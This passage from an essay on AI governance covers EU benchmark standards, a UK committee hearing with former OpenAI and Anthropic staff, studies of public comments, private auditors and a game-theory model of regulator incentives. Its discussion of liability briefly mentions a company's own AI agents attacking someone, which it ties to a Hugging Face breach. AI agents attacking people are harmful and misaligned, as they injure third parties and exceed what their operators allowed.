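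Paskov and colleagues proposed that a vetted group of independent researchers keep these standards up to date for the European Union. A fixed standard would soon lose its value, for instance because test questions leak into the data companies use to train new models. The group could sit within the scientific panel that the AI Act created, or within an advisory forum where Europe's main standards body has a permanent seat. The panel is probably the safer choice because its members are independent experts, while the forum brings together many interests.

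The proposal was partly intended for the working groups drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Paskov and colleagues suggested that the code could commit developers to helping the taskforce. Because the drafting took months and had named chairs, researchers outside the companies could offer wording before the text was final. For the Bletchley Park summit, by contrast, the UK government published the programme before two of its four official consultation events.

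### Who has to answer whom?

The order in which a government hears people can matter as much as whom it invites. At Bletchley Park, the companies met national leaders on the second day, while unions had no seat. UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a different arrangement, which the British MPs tried on 13 October 2026.

Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke first and explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. The MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and asked how they worked with the AI Security Institute. Institute staff and senior officials spoke last. Parliament recorded the session and promised a transcript.

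This arrangement limited the companies' influence in two ways. The former employees knew enough to dispute technical claims, which reduced the companies' information advantage, and the executives had to respond to criticism instead of choosing their own subject. The arrangement works less well for people without inside knowledge, such as a worker fired by an algorithm, who may not know which question would embarrass the company. The MPs also needed the companies' answers, since people who resign in protest are not typical employees.

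### What public comments can add

A written consultation is open to far more people than a hearing. For their study of American public comments, which found that businesses cite relatively little evidence, Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments from ten federal agencies' consultations. But they excluded the 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, and individuals had written about 80 per cent of these. The exclusion was reasonable because short comments rarely contain citations. But most people who tell an agency what AI has done to them will not cite sources, so the study provides little evidence about what they contribute.

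It also suggests that businesses can leave some of the work to their trade associations. For comments of the same length, trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many sources as businesses did, and more than three times as many legal ones. These associations often represent the same firms, so a company can send a thinly sourced comment under its own name while its association makes the legal argument. The figure for businesses alone therefore understates what industry as a whole submits.

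Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between types of organisation in how much they cited their own work, although they had expected businesses to do so more than others. Just 38 of the 779 commenters in this part of the study made 55 per cent of the self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. An agency worried about narrow evidence should look for individual organisations that keep citing themselves, including ones it likes.

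None of this shows whose comments changed a rule, and many of the consultations have not yet led to one. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. When agencies cited a comment, they made no accompanying change to the binding text in roughly two-thirds of cases. Love thinks agencies often mention comments to protect their rules in court. A government can therefore list hundreds of contributors without taking any of their advice. Comparing the draft with the final text is a better way to see whose advice it took.

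The researchers also cite a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. This preference is understandable, but it favours people who can afford to collect data. If many individuals report the same harm without evidence, an agency could pay for a study itself.

### Auditors for hire

Government testers cannot examine everything, so outside auditors will probably do much of the checking. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor and can drop one whose findings it dislikes.

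Under the AI Act, according to Paskov and colleagues, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must test them, but the AI Office can also test a model itself or appoint qualified independent experts to do so. These experts have less reason to please the developer because they answer to the regulator, which can demand safety measures, remove the model from the market and impose fines.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by the policy analyst Dean Ball, proposes a compromise in which government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a high standard of care. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those certified would receive protection from tort liability for harm caused when customers misuse their models. The private bodies would compete on cost, standards and methods of checking.

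In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and that rules should apply to companies rather than models. A model threshold that covers only the frontier today will soon cover much smaller firms as the technology advances, and rules for companies could also cover models used only internally. The Hugging Face breach strengthens the case for covering internal models.

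The weakness of Ball's plan is that inspection bodies compete for customers, and they can do so by making inspections easier as well as better. Ball recognises the danger of a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it. Still, a lenient certificate under his plan would do more damage than a lenient audit under the accord, because it would also take away some victims' right to compensation. As he describes it, the protection from liability covers misuse by a company's customers, so it should not help a company whose own agents attack someone.

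### Paying a regulator when nothing goes wrong

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used game theory in *Both Eyes Open* to study a related scheme, the regulatory market, in which governments license private regulators and require every AI company to use one. Under Ball's plan, a company may stay out.

In the model, a private regulator chooses whether to be careful or careless. A careful regulator spends one more unit of money and has a 60 per cent chance of catching an unsafe company, while a careless one catches none. Companies see which kind of regulator they face before deciding whether to cut corners, but the government can't tell directly which regulators are careful.

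The government could pay a regulator a bounty of 1.2 units for catching an unsafe company. Or it could pay the regulator 1.2 units in advance and take the money back if the regulator misses an unsafe company. Bova and colleagues call this second scheme a vigilant incentive. The table shows what a regulator earns with the model's default figures.

| What companies do | Bounty: careful | Bounty: careless | Vigilant: careful | Vigilant: careless |
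|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always behave safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Behave safely only under a careful regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Never behave safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The middle row shows why the bounty fails. A careful regulator deters companies from cutting corners, but then it has nobody to catch and no income to cover its costs. It learns to be careless, and the companies go back to cutting corners. The bounty pays nothing for deterrence, which is the most valuable result, though it looks efficient because the government pays only when the regulator catches someone.

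Under the vigilant incentive, the careful regulator keeps its 1.2 units and ends up 0.2 ahead, while the careless one loses the payment when its companies misbehave. In general, if being careful costs *c* more and a careless regulator has a chance *q* of catching a company, the payment has to exceed *c*/(1 − *q*²). With the default figures, any payment above one unit is enough.

The scheme can still fail. If companies always behave safely, a careless regulator earns more than a careful one, so regulators may grow complacent until companies start cheating again. Even careful regulators miss so much that they lose money if companies never behave safely. In that case, being careful would become profitable only if the payment rose to about 2.8 units. Bova and colleagues prefer a lower payment because a very generous one would also deter companies from taking risks that society would accept.

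A government can take money back only if it finds out that a regulator missed something, so it also needs to do its own monitoring. Private auditors cannot replace a body like the AI Security Institute, because they need one to check their work.

The numbers come from assumptions, and the model has 50 regulators and 50 companies that gradually copy their more successful peers. There are far fewer frontier developers, and they probably plan further ahead. The model also matches companies with regulators, so it leaves out the danger that a company will seek out a lenient one. To deal with both problems, a government would have to assign the auditors and penalize them for what they miss, and the White House accord does neither.

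### Checks for the next summit

A reader doesn't need to understand the technology to ask these questions about a summit:

1. Have the host's own experts tested the models under discussion, and can anyone withdraw their access? Britain's testers had no access to Mythos 5.1 when it came out.
2. Who can act on a bad result? OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs that they would respond to a warning, but they would judge the evidence themselves.
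3. Do company executives have to answer informed critics in public? The MPs' hearing in October shows that this takes little more than a change in the order of speakers.
4. What changed between the draft and the final text? American agencies often cite comments without changing the rule.
5. Who chooses the auditor, and what does the auditor lose by missing something? In the model by Bova and colleagues, regulators stay careful only if a miss costs them money.
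6. What have the companies given the host? The credits for Britain's biosecurity lab could be worth twice the public's contribution, and readers know this only because the government announced it.
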